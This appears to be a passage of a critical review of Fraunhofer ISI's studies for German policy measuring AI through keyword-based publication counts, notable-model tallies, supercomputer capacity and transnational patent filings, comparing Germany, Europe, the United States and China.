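# Fraunhofer ISI's patent and publication analyses of artificial intelligence for German policy

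## How Fraunhofer ISI came to define and count AI, 2022 to 2024

The Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (Fraunhofer ISI) in Karlsruhe studies how new technologies arise and spread, and advises governments on them. It belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's main organisation for applied research, and dates from 1972, according to its anniversary volume, *gemeinsam Zukunft gestalten*. Part of its work is to measure how Germany and Europe compare with the United States, China and others in artificial intelligence (AI), mainly by counting scientific publications and patents.

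Fraunhofer ISI does much of this work for the Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation (EFI), the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation, which reports to the German government every year. EFI commissions studies from research institutes as the empirical basis for its recommendations, as DZHW's *Ergebnisse von öffentlicher und privater Forschung* explains. The studies cover much more than AI. The economics catalogue RePEc numbers the 2022 studies up to 14, and the last is on cooperation between science and business. The institutes alone are responsible for the results. Fraunhofer ISI and the Austrian Institute of Technology wrote the study on AI in Europe, *Wege zur Stärkung der Forschung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Europa* (Weber, Dachs and colleagues, 2026), and EFI had no influence on the text, according to the imprint.

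### What publications and patents can indicate

Bibliometrics measures research by counting publications, citations and co-authorships. The number of papers shows how much research a country produces, and citations give some indication of whether anyone used it. Patents are closer to the market, and according to Fraunhofer ISI's *Results of Public and Private Research*, they "mirror the output of application-oriented research and development". EFI uses both publications and patents to estimate how well a country masters a technology, and looks at trade to assess whether the country can get hold of it at all.

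Patent and publication counts can miss advances in AI. The OECD cautions that patents are very important in pharmaceuticals, chemicals and mechanical engineering but less so in the digital economy, where innovations take the form of software, AI and services. A company could build one of the world's best language models, patent little of it and publish nothing, and the model would barely appear in either count.

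Whole counting and fractional counting treat international joint papers differently. If a researcher in Karlsruhe and a researcher in Paris write a paper together, whole counting credits Germany and France with one paper each, while fractional counting gives each country half. Under whole counting, country totals can therefore add up to more than the number of papers that exist. For example, *Definition of the research and innovation field of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Beckert and Kroll, 2024) uses figures from the Dutch software company Zeta Alpha that attribute 78 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2020 to the United States and 27 to China, which makes 105 for those two countries alone.

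Whole counting measures how many papers a country took part in, while fractional counting measures how much of the work it did. Both methods are valid, but whole counting favours countries whose researchers often write with foreign partners. This matters when comparing Germany with a large country whose researchers mostly write with each other.

### The key-technologies study of 2022

AI first appears in this line of work as one technology among many. For its 2022 report, EFI commissioned Fraunhofer ISI to assess how Germany was doing in "key technologies", meaning those that contribute substantially to prosperity and competitiveness and on which much else in an economy depends. *Schlüsseltechnologien* (Kroll, Berghäuser and colleagues, 2022) is the resulting 200-page study.

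EFI calls the choice of which technologies deserve the label complex and controversial. Kroll's team drew on selections that European and German monitoring reports and strategy papers already used, and arrived at 13 technologies in four areas: production, materials, bio and life sciences, and digital technologies. AI is one of six in the digital area, along with big data, the internet of things, microelectronics, digital security and digital mobility. Robotics is classed under production. A paper can count towards several digital technologies if its content fits.

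EFI looked only at the supply side, meaning who researches, develops and trades a technology. A machine builder or hospital that uses AI software from abroad, however well, does not appear in such figures, except perhaps as an importer.

EFI used the study's data to compare average yearly output at the start of the period, 2000 to 2002, with the average at its end. In 2017 to 2019, China published the most on AI, followed by the EU-27 as a whole, the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Chinese output had grown 14.6-fold and South Korean output 7.5-fold. Output had grown 3.7-fold in the EU-27 and 3.2-fold in both Germany and the United States, far less than in China.

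Germany's position looks worse in patents. EFI counted transnational applications, which are filed through the international route or directly with the European Patent Office. For 2016 to 2018, the United States had the most, followed by China, Japan, the EU-27, South Korea and Germany. German AI applications had grown 2.8-fold since the start of the century, the least of any country compared. They had grown 5.4-fold in Japan, 5.8-fold in the United States and 19.7-fold in South Korea. China had almost no applications at the start, so it has no usable growth factor. The Bundestag paper also shows a particularly marked German trade disadvantage in AI, among other technologies.

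EFI reads a higher growth factor for the country behind as a sign that it is closing the gap. That is right in proportional terms, but the absolute gap can still widen. For example, if a country goes from 100 papers to 300 while the leader goes from 1,000 to 2,000, it has grown faster, but the gap has increased from 900 papers to 1,700.

Kroll and colleagues concluded that, across the whole portfolio of technologies, Germany was still well placed internationally but had lost its formerly outsized leading role in important areas. For AI alone, the patent figures support this conclusion much better than the publication figures do. All these figures end in 2018 or 2019, years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they hardly cover generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, speech or other content.

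### The puzzle of 2024

China had for years ranked first in the usual country comparisons of AI papers and citations. Yet beginning with ChatGPT in late 2022, the most widely discussed advances came from the United States. This made the rankings look odd and raised the question of whether they measured the wrong thing.

Beckert and Kroll report two explanations that were circulating. One was that China simply has many more AI researchers. The other came from some American observers, who claimed that Chinese work lacked substance and that Chinese language models trailed by two or three years. Beckert and Kroll themselves suspected that the explanation lay in how AI was defined. AI covers quite different technologies, methods and applications, so a ranking depends on which of them it includes, and many published rankings do not disclose this.

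The federal research ministry funded their November 2024 discussion paper as part of a project on privacy and democracy in the age of AI, not as an EFI study. The two researchers compared eight bibliometric studies and a database of machine learning models kept by the research group Epoch AI, looked at how textbooks and degree programmes divide up the field, and interviewed 18 experts between March and September 2024. The paper includes the experts' comments at various points rather than in a separate chapter, so readers mostly cannot tell which expert's comments led to the inclusion of which keyword.

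### Three lists that disagree

In practice, a bibliometric definition of AI is a list of search terms, and a paper counts as AI if its title, abstract or keywords contain one of them. Three of the lists that Beckert and Kroll examined show how much the choice of terms can vary.

In 2020, the OECD published 168 AI-related terms that it had extracted by text mining from publications, patents and software on GitHub. Expert reviewers marked 39 of them as "somewhat general", including "robot", "text mining" and "image processing". A search for "robot" also returns many papers that are not about AI, such as papers on gearboxes.

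Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021) tried to be stricter. They began with more than 40,000 documents from selected journals and subject categories, extracted 204 frequent keywords, and checked how often each occurred together with ten core terms such as "machine learning" and "expert system". They accepted the 28 keywords with an overlap of at least 70% and, after manual review, another 62 with an overlap between 30% and 70%. The procedure was careful, but it excluded "computer vision", "chatbots" and "generative model", which missed the threshold at the time.

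The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, compiled its list of 104 terms by hand. The list includes "computer vision", as well as "text mining" and "image processing", two terms that the OECD's reviewers found too general. CSET also tested the list against other ways of finding AI papers. In its database, the keywords found 2.5 million papers, a classifier trained on the subject categories of the preprint server arXiv found 2.7 million, and a method based on clusters of related research found only 1.7 million. The classifier found 81% of the papers from the relevant AI conferences, compared with 50% for the keywords.

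That last figure should concern anyone who relies on keywords, because a respectable list of over a hundred terms missed half of the papers from AI conferences, where much new work first appears.

None of the three lists contains "large language models", the systems trained on huge amounts of text that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. The OECD's list and that of Liu and colleagues came too early to include the term, but CSET's came out in July 2023. Lists based on the literature always lag behind it, because a topic must first gather enough papers to be noticed.

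### Who leads depends on the measure

Having shown that the definitions differ, Beckert and Kroll went through the country comparisons built on them. In Stanford University's AI Index, which relies on CSET's keywords, China led in journal articles, in citations of journal articles and in the number of conference papers. Other measures put the United States in front:

| Measure | United States | China |
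|---|---|---|
| Citations of AI conference papers, 2021 | 23.86% | 22.02% |
| AI preprints, 2021 | 23.48% | 11.87% |
| Citations of AI preprints, 2021 | 29.22% | 20.98% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited of 2022 | 68 | 27 |
| Notable AI models, 2023 | 61 | 15 |

The bottom row comes from Epoch AI, which lists machine learning models it considers significant. The row for the most cited papers comes from Zeta Alpha. About half of those papers had authors at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft.

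China still leads when AI is split by subject alone. In the OECD's data for 2022, it published the most in all five available fields: computer vision, neural networks, language processing, robots and automation. Germany came fourth or fifth in each. An OECD report had used such data to call Germany a leader in robotics and automation, a claim that Beckert and Kroll tone down. Automation is also a small field, with about 5,000 papers worldwide in 2022, compared with about 100,000 in computer vision.

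The leading country changes when only the most cited papers are counted. A group at the University of Mannheim examined the 40 most cited AI preprints from January to September 2023. Thirty-six dealt with large language models, and the United States was well ahead, with China second. Language processing made up only 16% of all the preprints in the sample but half of the most cited ones. A count that gives every paper equal weight therefore largely hides the area where the United States was strongest.

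Zeta Alpha counted citations over 14 months at most, which is too short a time to know which papers will last.

China does not always come first, even in plain counts. Volker Brühl, writing in the journal *Wirtschaftsdienst* in 2023, counted ten years of papers in a computer science database that the University of Trier runs with the Schloss Dagstuhl centre. The United States came first with 38.7%, and Germany third. Beckert and Kroll suspect that the database over-represents German authors. When they checked another database, OpenAlex, Germany fell to fifth but the United States stayed first.

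The 2022 AI Index put the American share of conference citations at 29.52% and the Chinese share at 15.32%. The 2023 edition put the two shares less than two percentage points apart. Beckert and Kroll call this a rapid catch-up and say it is unclear whether the causes are real or methodological. But the data series in both editions end in 2021, so the difference seems much more likely to come from a change in data or method than from a change in the countries' research.

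Separating the publication types resolves part of the puzzle. China led in both papers and citations for journal articles, but not for preprints. For conference papers, it led in the number of papers but was narrowly behind in citations. The authors' summary overstates this evidence by putting China ahead in citations of both journal and conference papers.

### The ISI keyword list

No existing keyword list covered both older and newer forms of AI, so Beckert and Kroll made their own. The ISI keyword list has 19 main entries and 72 subordinate ones. It covers symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge and rules for a machine to reason with; statistical AI, in which the machine learns patterns from data; and applications of AI.

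The terms for symbolic AI include "knowledge graph", "case-based reasoning" and "fuzzy logic AND AI". Statistical AI has the most terms, including "random forest", "support vector machine", "large language models" and "foundation models". The application terms include "machine translation", "humanoid robot", "automation AND AI" and "protein AND artificial intelligence".

The ISI list uses AND to restrict broad search terms. "Image processing" on its own would bring in decades of camera engineering, so it counts only together with "deep learning". The researchers arrived at these combinations by trial, dropping terms that produced very few hits, narrowing those that produced too many irrelevant ones, and comparing partial results with those of other studies.

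The list's breadth may be useful for measuring how widely a country's scientists use AI, but it adds a lot of noise to a measure of who is advancing AI. If an ecologist uses a random forest, now a routine statistical tool, to sort satellite pictures by tree species, the paper counts as AI just as much as one that introduces a new way to train language models. The search terms "mobile robot", "recommender system" and "decision support system" are not combined with a second required term through AND, so a paper on the wheels of a warehouse robot is also counted.

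CSET's test showed that a broad list of search terms can return irrelevant papers and still miss relevant ones. Beckert and Kroll criticize earlier lists for omitting "transformer", the network design behind modern language models, but their own list omits it too. They do not explain why. They may have left it out because it would also return papers on electrical equipment, but they could have used AND to combine it with another term. They also do not publish a test like CSET's, so the shares of false hits and missed papers are unknown.

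The paper also contains no country ranking based on the new list, and all its comparisons use other people's definitions. It therefore leaves open whether the ISI list would have resolved the puzzle about China. Counts based on the list are also hard to compare with the 2022 figures, in which robotics and big data were separate technologies from AI. The ISI list has both as main entries under AI, so some growth between the two counts would come from the broader definition.

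### Old fields and "advanced" AI

The list, made two years after ChatGPT's release, still included expert systems and fuzzy logic, although Beckert and Kroll granted that language models dominated research in 2024. They argued that these older fields, now called "good old-fashioned AI", had contributed to progress and might become important again. Language models are unreliable and make things up, and Beckert and Kroll thought that combining them with explicit knowledge and rules, an approach called hybrid AI, was a promising remedy. Older methods might also help in specialised applications that cannot rely on enormous computing power. If the older methods did regain importance, a list restricted to language models would have left out relevant research.

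This is a decent argument for keeping the terms, but a weaker one for adding all the hits into one total. A country strong in expert systems and a country strong in language models can have the same total, so a minister could not use it to tell them apart. The authors seem to know this, since they offer the list as a starting point for finer searches.

In 2024 Beckert and Kroll ranked large language models as the most advanced AI for such a search, because these models demand special expertise, huge amounts of data and enormous computing capacity. They did not want to rely on the obvious measure, computing power used in training, even though it is simple, can be converted into money, and was already the basis for regulatory thresholds in the European Union and the United States. Later models might do the same with less computing power in training. Beckert and Kroll point to OpenAI's o1, which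 by their account needed less computation in training and more when answering. Specialised models for medicine or logistics can also do demanding work on modest hardware. Scores on performance tests are no firmer a basis, since the field had no standard test and small changes to a model could change its score.

Beckert and Kroll ended up without a general scale of quality, and think each study has to set its own measure to suit its question. They suggest treating terms like "hybrid AI" and "embodied AI" as signs of sophisticated work, or combining entries on the list with phrases such as "high performance computing" and "advanced machine learning". This looks like the weakest part of the paper, because an author who writes "advanced machine learning" in an abstract is describing how they want the work to be seen. The citation data Beckert and Kroll assembled cover short time windows, but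 at least record what other researchers found worth using.

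## Publications and AI models in the 2026 study

Beckert and Kroll published their list of AI search terms in 2024 without using it to rank countries. The 2026 study includes such a ranking, in a chapter they wrote with four colleagues. The chapter also counts the important AI models that each country helped to develop, and Germany looks much weaker by this measure than in the count of papers.

### The count of papers

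Weber and colleagues searched Scopus, Elsevier's database of scientific literature, for the ISI keywords. They included research articles, conference papers, reviews, letters and notes, and assigned each paper to countries by the institutions its authors listed. They used whole counting, arguing that nobody can divide up jointly created knowledge afterwards.

The document types do not include preprints. In the older figures that Beckert and Kroll collected, the United States was well ahead of China in preprints, so leaving them out probably makes China's lead look bigger. The table shows the results for 2024, and its last column gives generative AI papers as a share of all AI papers.

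| | AI papers | On generative AI | Generative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 126,784 | 10,982 | 8.7% |
| EU-27 | 63,122 | 7,378 | 11.7% |
| United States | 52,821 | 8,936 | 16.9% |
| India | 51,593 | 2,799 | 5.4% |
| United Kingdom | 17,626 | 2,301 | 13.1% |
| Germany | 14,415 | 1,935 | 13.4% |
| South Korea | 12,350 | 1,252 | 10.1% |
| Italy | 10,858 | 1,664 | 15.3% |
| Canada | 10,426 | 1,351 | 13.0% |
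| Australia | 9,052 | 1,137 | 12.6% |
| Japan | 8,580 | 985 | 11.5% |

China overtook the United States in AI publications in 2017 and by 2024 was publishing 2.4 times as many. India's output has grown faster than that of the other leading countries and has almost caught up with that of the United States. The EU-27 has published more than the United States since 2022, and published about 20% more in 2024. Germany ranks fifth among individual countries, which the researchers consider about right for its population and the size of its science system.

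The totals are large partly because the keyword list is broad. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, puts the number of AI papers worldwide at about 258,000 for 2024, but it covers only English-language computer science papers that an automatic classifier identified. The ten countries in the table add up to about 314,000, although joint papers inflate that sum, and China leads in both counts.

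The study does not use citations to judge quality. Most of the papers had appeared in the previous two or three years and had hardly had time to be cited, and the calculation requires a complete database, which the researchers had only up to 2022. These are good reasons not to rank the 2024 papers by citations, but weaker reasons to omit citation analysis altogether, because the study also counts papers from 2018, which had had plenty of time to be cited. Comparing citations of the 2018 papers would have missed the boom in generative AI, but it would have given some idea of whose work other researchers used.

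Stanford HAI found in its AI Index that China received 20.6% of all citations of AI papers in 2024, Europe 19.5% and the United States 12.6%. Europe and the United States received more citations relative to their output than China, which published 17.8% of the papers, compared with 11.1% for Europe and 7.3% for the United States. These ratios are rough, because 39% of the papers had no identifiable country. The American lead among the 100 most cited papers, which was part of what made the older rankings look so odd, is shrinking. The United States had 64 of these papers in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's number rose from 33 to 41.

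### Generative AI

Twelve of the search terms identify papers on generative AI, including "large language models", "foundation models" and "generative adversarial networks", an older technique for producing images. China again published the most papers, but the United States was much closer behind than in AI as a whole. The number of generative AI papers began to grow rapidly in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

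Weber and colleagues also compared generative AI's share of each country's AI research. In their chart, Singapore ranks first with 20%, followed by the United States, Israel, Switzerland and Germany. They interpret a high share as a sign that a country took up the trend early or helped start it, and conclude that German researchers have not missed the rise of generative AI. They add that no country in Europe is stronger than Germany on this indicator.

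That last claim contradicts the study's chart, in which Switzerland ranks one place above Germany. The claim would be correct for the EU-27 if the chart were right about Italy, but the published counts work out to 15.3% for Italy and 13.4% for Germany. The chart puts Italy well below Germany, between Finland and Japan. Italy would need about 1,300 papers on generative AI to rank there, but the study reports 1,664. The researchers do not explain the difference.

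The text also gives China's generative share as about 6%, while the counts give 8.7%. At 6%, China would have published about 7,600 papers on generative AI, fewer than the United States, which would contradict the study's own ranking. The chart places China between Taiwan and Turkey, whose counts work out at 9.8% and 6.9%, so the mistake is probably in the text. The text has other such errors, including listing Ireland among non-European countries where the chart has the country code for Iran.

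The claim about Germany holds only in a more modest form. Germany's generative share is above the EU average and about the same as Britain's, but clearly below that of the United States, which also publishes more than four times as many papers on the subject.

### Basic and applied research

Some people suspect that Germany can now do little more than apply AI that others have invented. To test this, the researchers looked at the fields in which AI papers appeared in 2023. They treated papers in engineering journals, including chemical engineering and energy, as applied research, and papers in core AI disciplines such as computer science as basic research.

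Engineering journals published almost half or more of the AI papers from China, India, South Korea, Taiwan and several other countries, but at most slightly over a third of those from Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Weber and colleagues conclude that Germany can develop original AI solutions as well as apply existing ones.

The chart counts engineering as "applied" research and all other fields, including medicine and biology, as "basic" research. If doctors run existing software on MRI scans and publish the results in a medical journal, their paper is counted as basic, while fundamental work on machine learning published in electrical engineering journals is counted as applied. The chart therefore does not show how original the research is. Even a perfect measure of basic research would not show this, because a theoretical paper can still add very little.

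Still, the conclusion may well be true. Germans have helped to develop some of the models on Epoch AI's list, which is better evidence of original work than a journal category. EFI's *Kurzfassung* (2026), the summary of its yearly report, calls Germany relatively weak in AI, mainly in its ability to produce innovations and less so in research.

The study qualifies its good news by adding that China publishes ten times as much basic AI research as Germany, but the reported figures do not support this number. China published 8.8 times as many AI papers as Germany overall, and a smaller share of its papers is basic research. If half of the Chinese papers and two thirds of the German ones are basic, China has about 63,000 and Germany about 9,600, a ratio of 6.6 to 1. The journal shares are for 2023 and the totals for 2024, but China's lead has been growing, so using 2023 totals is unlikely to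 raise the ratio to ten.

Germany specialises in robotics, which accounts for slightly more than 3% of its AI papers, a share that only Japan exceeds. That is about 430 papers a year, fewer than the United States or China publishes. Computer vision, which is used to sort medical scans or spot faults in production, accounts for less than 6% of AI papers in Germany and more than 10% in India. The researchers call results for such narrow fields indicative at best.

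### Joint papers with other countries

About 52% of German AI papers have a co-author abroad. The rate is 48% for the EU-27, 45% for the United States, 39% for Japan, 33% for South Korea and 22% for China. China's rate rose to about 27% by 2020 and then fell by five percentage points. The number of Chinese papers with co-authors abroad kept growing, and Weber and colleagues think the rate fell because total Chinese output grew faster, rather than because China deliberately turned inward.

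Because the study uses whole counting, these rates affect the main ranking. If every international paper involved exactly two countries, fractional counting would reduce Germany's total by 26% and China's by 11%, and the ratio of China's total to Germany's would rise from 8.8 to 10.6.

American researchers are German researchers' most important foreign partners and took part in 28% of Germany's international AI papers from 2021 to 2023. British researchers took part in 18%, and Chinese researchers in 14%, up from 8% in 2016–2018. Researchers in other EU countries together took part in 47%.

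The United States and China remain each other's most important partners, and the study finds no fundamental change in this pattern. However, its tables show that the share of China's international AI papers with American participation fell from 42% in the earlier period to 30% in the later one, although the number of joint papers tripled from 5,803 to 17,531.

### Notable AI models

The researchers also used Epoch AI's list of notable AI models, which had 954 entries in May 2025, because a country can publish thousands of papers without building an AI system that anyone else uses. According to the edition of the AI Index they used, the United States released 40 new notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe 3.

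Epoch AI had not published a more detailed breakdown for Europe, so Weber and colleagues counted participations themselves, again with whole counting. From 2016 to 2024, the United Kingdom had 102 participations, France 48 and Germany 24, which put Germany seventh in the world. For 2022 to 2024 alone, the United Kingdom had 42, France 31 and Germany 8.

Almost two thirds of France's participations fall in the last three years. Germany's eight are exactly a third of its total for nine years, so its activity was no higher than its nine-year average while the field grew rapidly. Germany compares even less well with Britain, which published 22% more AI papers in 2024 but took part in five times as many notable models from 2022 to 2024.

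Italy is the extreme case. It published more AI papers in 2024 than France and ranks sixth in the world for papers on generative AI, yet the researchers found no notable model with Italian participation. This is probably partly because papers and models come from different kinds of institutions. Stanford HAI found that universities and other academic institutions produced 68% of AI papers in 2024, while companies alone produced 92% of the notable models of 2025. A country with many AI researchers at universities but few companies that train large models will therefore publish many papers and produce few notable models.

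Counting participations favours Europe as a whole because the researchers added up the participations of all European countries, including Britain and Switzerland. A model developed jointly in London, Paris and Munich therefore counts three times for Europe, while one developed in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen counts once for China. This helps explain why Europe comes out slightly ahead of China for 2022 to 2024, although China was well ahead in the AI Index by the end of that period.

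The study also misdescribes how a model gets on the list. A model has to meet only one criterion, but the study's wording suggests that it needs at least 1,000 citations, training costs of more than a million dollars and active users. Epoch AI's 2024 documentation, the *Epoch Database Guide*, already accepted any one of several criteria, including an improvement on the best previous result in a recognised test. The current rules, in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, have raised the citation threshold to 5,000. A model can also qualify through its training cost, more than a million monthly users, historical significance or the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

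Weber and colleagues equate a place on the list with a high standard of research, but a company can get a place by spending enough money, even if no scientist ever cites its model. The looser rules also make Italy's absence more striking, since a model could qualify in several ways and no Italian model did. Epoch AI may have overlooked some, as its staff compile the list by hand from publications, news and announcements by leading laboratories, and coverage is thinner in specialised fields.

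The newest figures are worse for Europe. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 2 from Europe. Of the European models, one is from Britain, one is from France and none is from Germany.

Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, so its counts for recent years tend to be too low at first. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new models fell in all major regions in 2025. If so, the 2024 figures must since have risen to more than 50 for the United States and more than 30 for China, which is more than twice the 15 Chinese models that the study cites. Europe's slight lead over China in participations is based on the list from May 2025 and has probably disappeared.

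### Supercomputers

Training large models takes a lot of computing power, and a common explanation for Europe's weakness is that it has too little. Weber and colleagues checked this against the November 2024 edition of the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. American machines together reached almost 6.5 million teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second), while Japan's reached 940,710 and Italy's 849,088. Germany came fifth with less than half of Italy's capacity. The 18 EU countries on the list had about 2.5 million teraflops in total.

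The researchers doubt that computing power explains much, because France contributed to many notable models despite a shortage of it, while Italy had the machines but contributed to none. Italy is a poor example, though, because more than half of its capacity, 477,900 teraflops, comes from one computer, HPC6, which belongs to the energy company Eni. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2024), HPC6 was new on that list, so it can hardly have helped Italian researchers train models in the years before.

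HPC6 also undermines the study's statement that AI researchers in Italy have more than twice as much computing power as German scientists. Without it, Italy has about 371,000 teraflops, less than Finland's largest computer, LUMI, has alone. Since the study ranks Germany above Finland, Italy would then rank below Germany.

The Top500 is a weak guide to AI capacity in general. As heise online's *Forschungszentrum Jülich celebrates Europe's first Exaflops Supercomputer* points out, the ranking uses only calculations with very precise, 64-bit numbers, whereas AI can often work with less precision. The order can also change with the test, as it did in November 2024, when the American computer Frontier was a third faster than Aurora in the official ranking but slightly slower in a test that mixes levels of precision.

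Many machines are also missing from the list, because operators submit their results voluntarily and the Chinese national laboratories do not take part (The Next Platform, 2025). According to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), China is known to have several computers with a million teraflops or more. Weber and colleagues warn readers about the Chinese figure but do not mention AI companies' private computing clusters, which are at least as important here because companies develop nearly all notable models. Only one of the ten fastest computers on the 2024 list, Microsoft's Eagle, belonged to a leading AI company.

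Germany's position has changed considerably since then. JUPITER, a European supercomputer at the research centre in Jülich, entered the list in June 2025 with 793,400 teraflops and has been listed at one million since November 2025, according to TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*. That is more than the total for Italy or Japan in the study's table, and adding it to Germany's total would move the country from fifth place to second. According to Fraunhofer ISI, the project ran until the end of September 2025, so the June list was available before it ended. The study, dated February 2026, could at least have mentioned the machine.

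China's seventh place in the table is also out of date. In June 2026 a Chinese computer, LineShine, entered the TOP500 list in first place with almost 2.2 million teraflops. It was still first in November, when JUPITER was fifth. According to TOP500 (2026), China had reported no other large system. LineShine alone has nearly as much measured computing power as all 18 EU countries on the 2024 list had together.

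## Patents and companies in the 2026 study

Besides papers and models, Weber and colleagues counted AI patents and AI companies. Germany ranks fifth among individual countries in patents, as it does in papers. Its patent filings have grown more than sevenfold in ten years, but worldwide filings have grown faster.

### How the patent count works

Weber and colleagues searched PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's statistical database, which collects published patents from more than 80 patent offices. They used the ISI keywords again and dated each hit by the year the applicant first applied to patent the invention anywhere in the world, because that date is closest to when the invention was made.

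The 2026 study counts only transnational patent applications, because applicants often file the same invention at several offices and adding up all the filings would count it several times. Transnational applications are all those filed under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which keeps open the option of patents in many countries, plus those filed at the European Patent Office without an earlier PCT application for the same invention. Suppose a company in Stuttgart files an invention at the German patent office in 2021, files a PCT application a year later, and then takes that application to the European Patent Office. The study counts these three filings as one application, dated 2021. If the company had filed only in Germany, the study would not count the invention at all.

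Economists at KfW, Germany's state development bank, treat transnational applications as a sign of important patents because applicants typically use them to seek protection in several countries (KfW Research, *Innovationswettbewerb*, 2025). The method gives European applicants a small advantage. A German company that only wants protection in France and Italy can file directly at the European Patent Office and be counted, while a Japanese company that files directly in the United States and China is not.

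The study counts each patent application for the applicant's country, not the inventor's. If Bosch applies for a patent on work its engineers did in India, the application counts for Germany. An application with applicants from several countries counts in full for each country.

The researchers used patent data released in January 2025, but their series ends in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. Patent offices typically publish applications 18 months after filing. An application first filed in December 2022 was therefore public by about June 2024, but one first filed in December 2023 was not public until about June 2025, after the data release.

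The count probably misses more software than machinery because of European patent law. The European Patent Office does not grant patents on computer programs "as such", only on computer-implemented inventions that solve a concrete technical problem by technical means. The US office does accept programs, according to Weber and colleagues. In Europe, a method that helps a scanner find tumours has a good chance of being patented, but a better way to train a language model may not. The study counts all applications, including those later refused, but a company that expects a refusal may never apply.

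### More filings, smaller share

| | Filings 2010–2012 | Filings 2020–2022 | World share 2010–2012 | World share 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 981 | 8,915 | 30% | 29% |
| China | 174 | 8,350 | 5% | 27% |
| EU-27 | 635 | 4,706 | 19% | 15% |
| Japan | 1,064 | 3,923 | 32% | 13% |
| South Korea | 270 | 3,268 | 8% | 11% |
| Germany | 230 | 1,709 | 7% | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 103 | 799 | 3% | 3% |
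| France | 120 | 724 | 4% | 2% |

German filings rose from 230 in the first period to 1,709 in the second, a factor of 7.4. Germany's share of world filings fell from about 7% to 5.5%, which implies that the world total grew by a factor of more than nine, from about 3,300 to about 31,000. Japan's share fell much more. Germany accounts for over a third of EU filings, followed by the Netherlands and France, each with less than half as many as Germany.

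The United States had a small lead over China of 565 patent filings for 2020 to 2022. Weber and colleagues report that China filed more than the United States every year from 2018 to 2021, so this lead must come entirely from 2022.

In the KfW study *Artificial intelligence in Germany*, Zimmermann (2024) puts Germany's share of AI patents at 6%, China's at 29% and the United States' at 27%. Zimmermann took these figures from EFI's 2024 report, which also counted transnational applications, so they are not independent confirmation. Zimmermann also cites a ranking of future technologies that Fraunhofer ISI made for KfW in 2021. AI came 20th in the ranking, which measured how promising each technology was for Germany and gave patents the most weight.

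By KfW Research's own count in *Digitalisierung*, German patent filings in digital technologies as a whole are only 6% higher than at the turn of the century, compared with 66% for the United States and 48% for Japan. German AI filings have grown far more than German digital filings overall.

### Why other counts put China far ahead

The near tie between the United States and China disappears when a count includes inventions that applicants protect only at home. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) counts patent families, each of which groups the applications for one invention. Inventors in China produced more than 38,000 generative AI families from 2014 to 2023, six times as many as inventors in the United States, according to UN News' *China-based inventors lead on global GenAI patents* (2024). WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) reports more than 43,000 Chinese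 families for 2024 and 2025 combined. The United States had about 4,380 in 2025.

For AI as a whole, Stanford HAI counts granted patents. China received 74.2% of those granted worldwide in 2024, as Business Today (2026) reports from the AI Index. The American share was 12.1%, according to the news service behind CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*

Patents filed only in the applicant's home country probably explain most of the gap between these counts and the study's. Only about 9% of the generative AI families published in 2025 had appeared in two or more jurisdictions, and WIPO notes that Chinese applicants typically file most of their patents only in China. Some single-jurisdiction families may still become international, since applicants often file at home first and extend their protection later.

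Counts of patent families measure how many inventions people try to protect anywhere, and counts of grants measure how many passed an office's examination. Transnational applications may not have passed any examination, but the applicants thought the inventions were worth the cost of seeking protection abroad. Counting these applications is probably the most useful measure for an exporting country like Germany, because it covers competitors in foreign markets. It may understate how much AI Chinese companies develop, though, since many can do well in their large home market without foreign patents.

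American AI patents also have more influence on later ones. CIW reports that they receive more than half of forward citations, which are citations in later patents. Part of this lead may be due to age, because older patents have had longer to collect citations and China's share of grants was below 20% a decade earlier.

Germany rose from seventh in WIPO's *Patent Landscape Report* on generative AI to sixth in the 2026 update, ahead of the United Kingdom. WIPO assigns patents to countries by the location of the inventors, not the applicants. Bosch alone has 368 patent families. OpenAI had only 35 patent filings at the end of 2025, and WIPO thinks it relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. The two companies' patent counts are therefore a poor measure of how good they are at generative AI.

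One applicant can also change a country's position. Japan's generative AI patent families rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, mostly because the technology investor SoftBank filed nearly 3,000.

### Did the pandemic cause the fall?

Worldwide AI patent filings in the study stayed at about 800 a year from 2000 to 2010, and from 2015 they grew by almost 2,000 every year. In 2021 and 2022, however, they fell in all the leading countries except the United Kingdom, South Korea and Sweden, and far more in China than in the United States. Weber and colleagues presume that the pandemic caused the decline and point to China's especially drastic restrictions.

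Another plausible cause is that China withdrew its patent subsidies. Chinese local governments had long paid applicants for filing patents, including international ones, which encouraged filings of little value. In January 2021 the national patent office told local governments to end subsidies for applications by the end of June. The timing fits, and the change would help explain why China's filings fell so much more than American ones. It cannot explain why filings also fell in Germany and Japan, so the pandemic or something else probably also contributed.

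WIPO's figures also cast doubt on whether lockdowns stopped Chinese companies from inventing. Worldwide, the number of generative AI patent families grew by about 45% a year from 2017 to 2023, and in each of those years China published more than all other countries combined. Generative AI may not be typical of the whole field, but these figures suggest that Chinese applicants kept filing at home while filing less abroad. If subsidies had inflated the earlier Chinese figures, the fall and America's return to first place are weak evidence about China's strength in AI.

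### Generative and industrial AI

The researchers also plotted generative AI and industrial AI separately. Each stays below 160 filings a year worldwide, compared with roughly 10,000 for all AI.

The search for generative AI used five expressions. One was "large language model" or its abbreviation. Three others paired "artificial intelligence" with "generative", "foundation model" or "chatbot". The last paired "multimodal" with "large language model", which could not add any patents because the first expression already covered every patent that mentions large language models.

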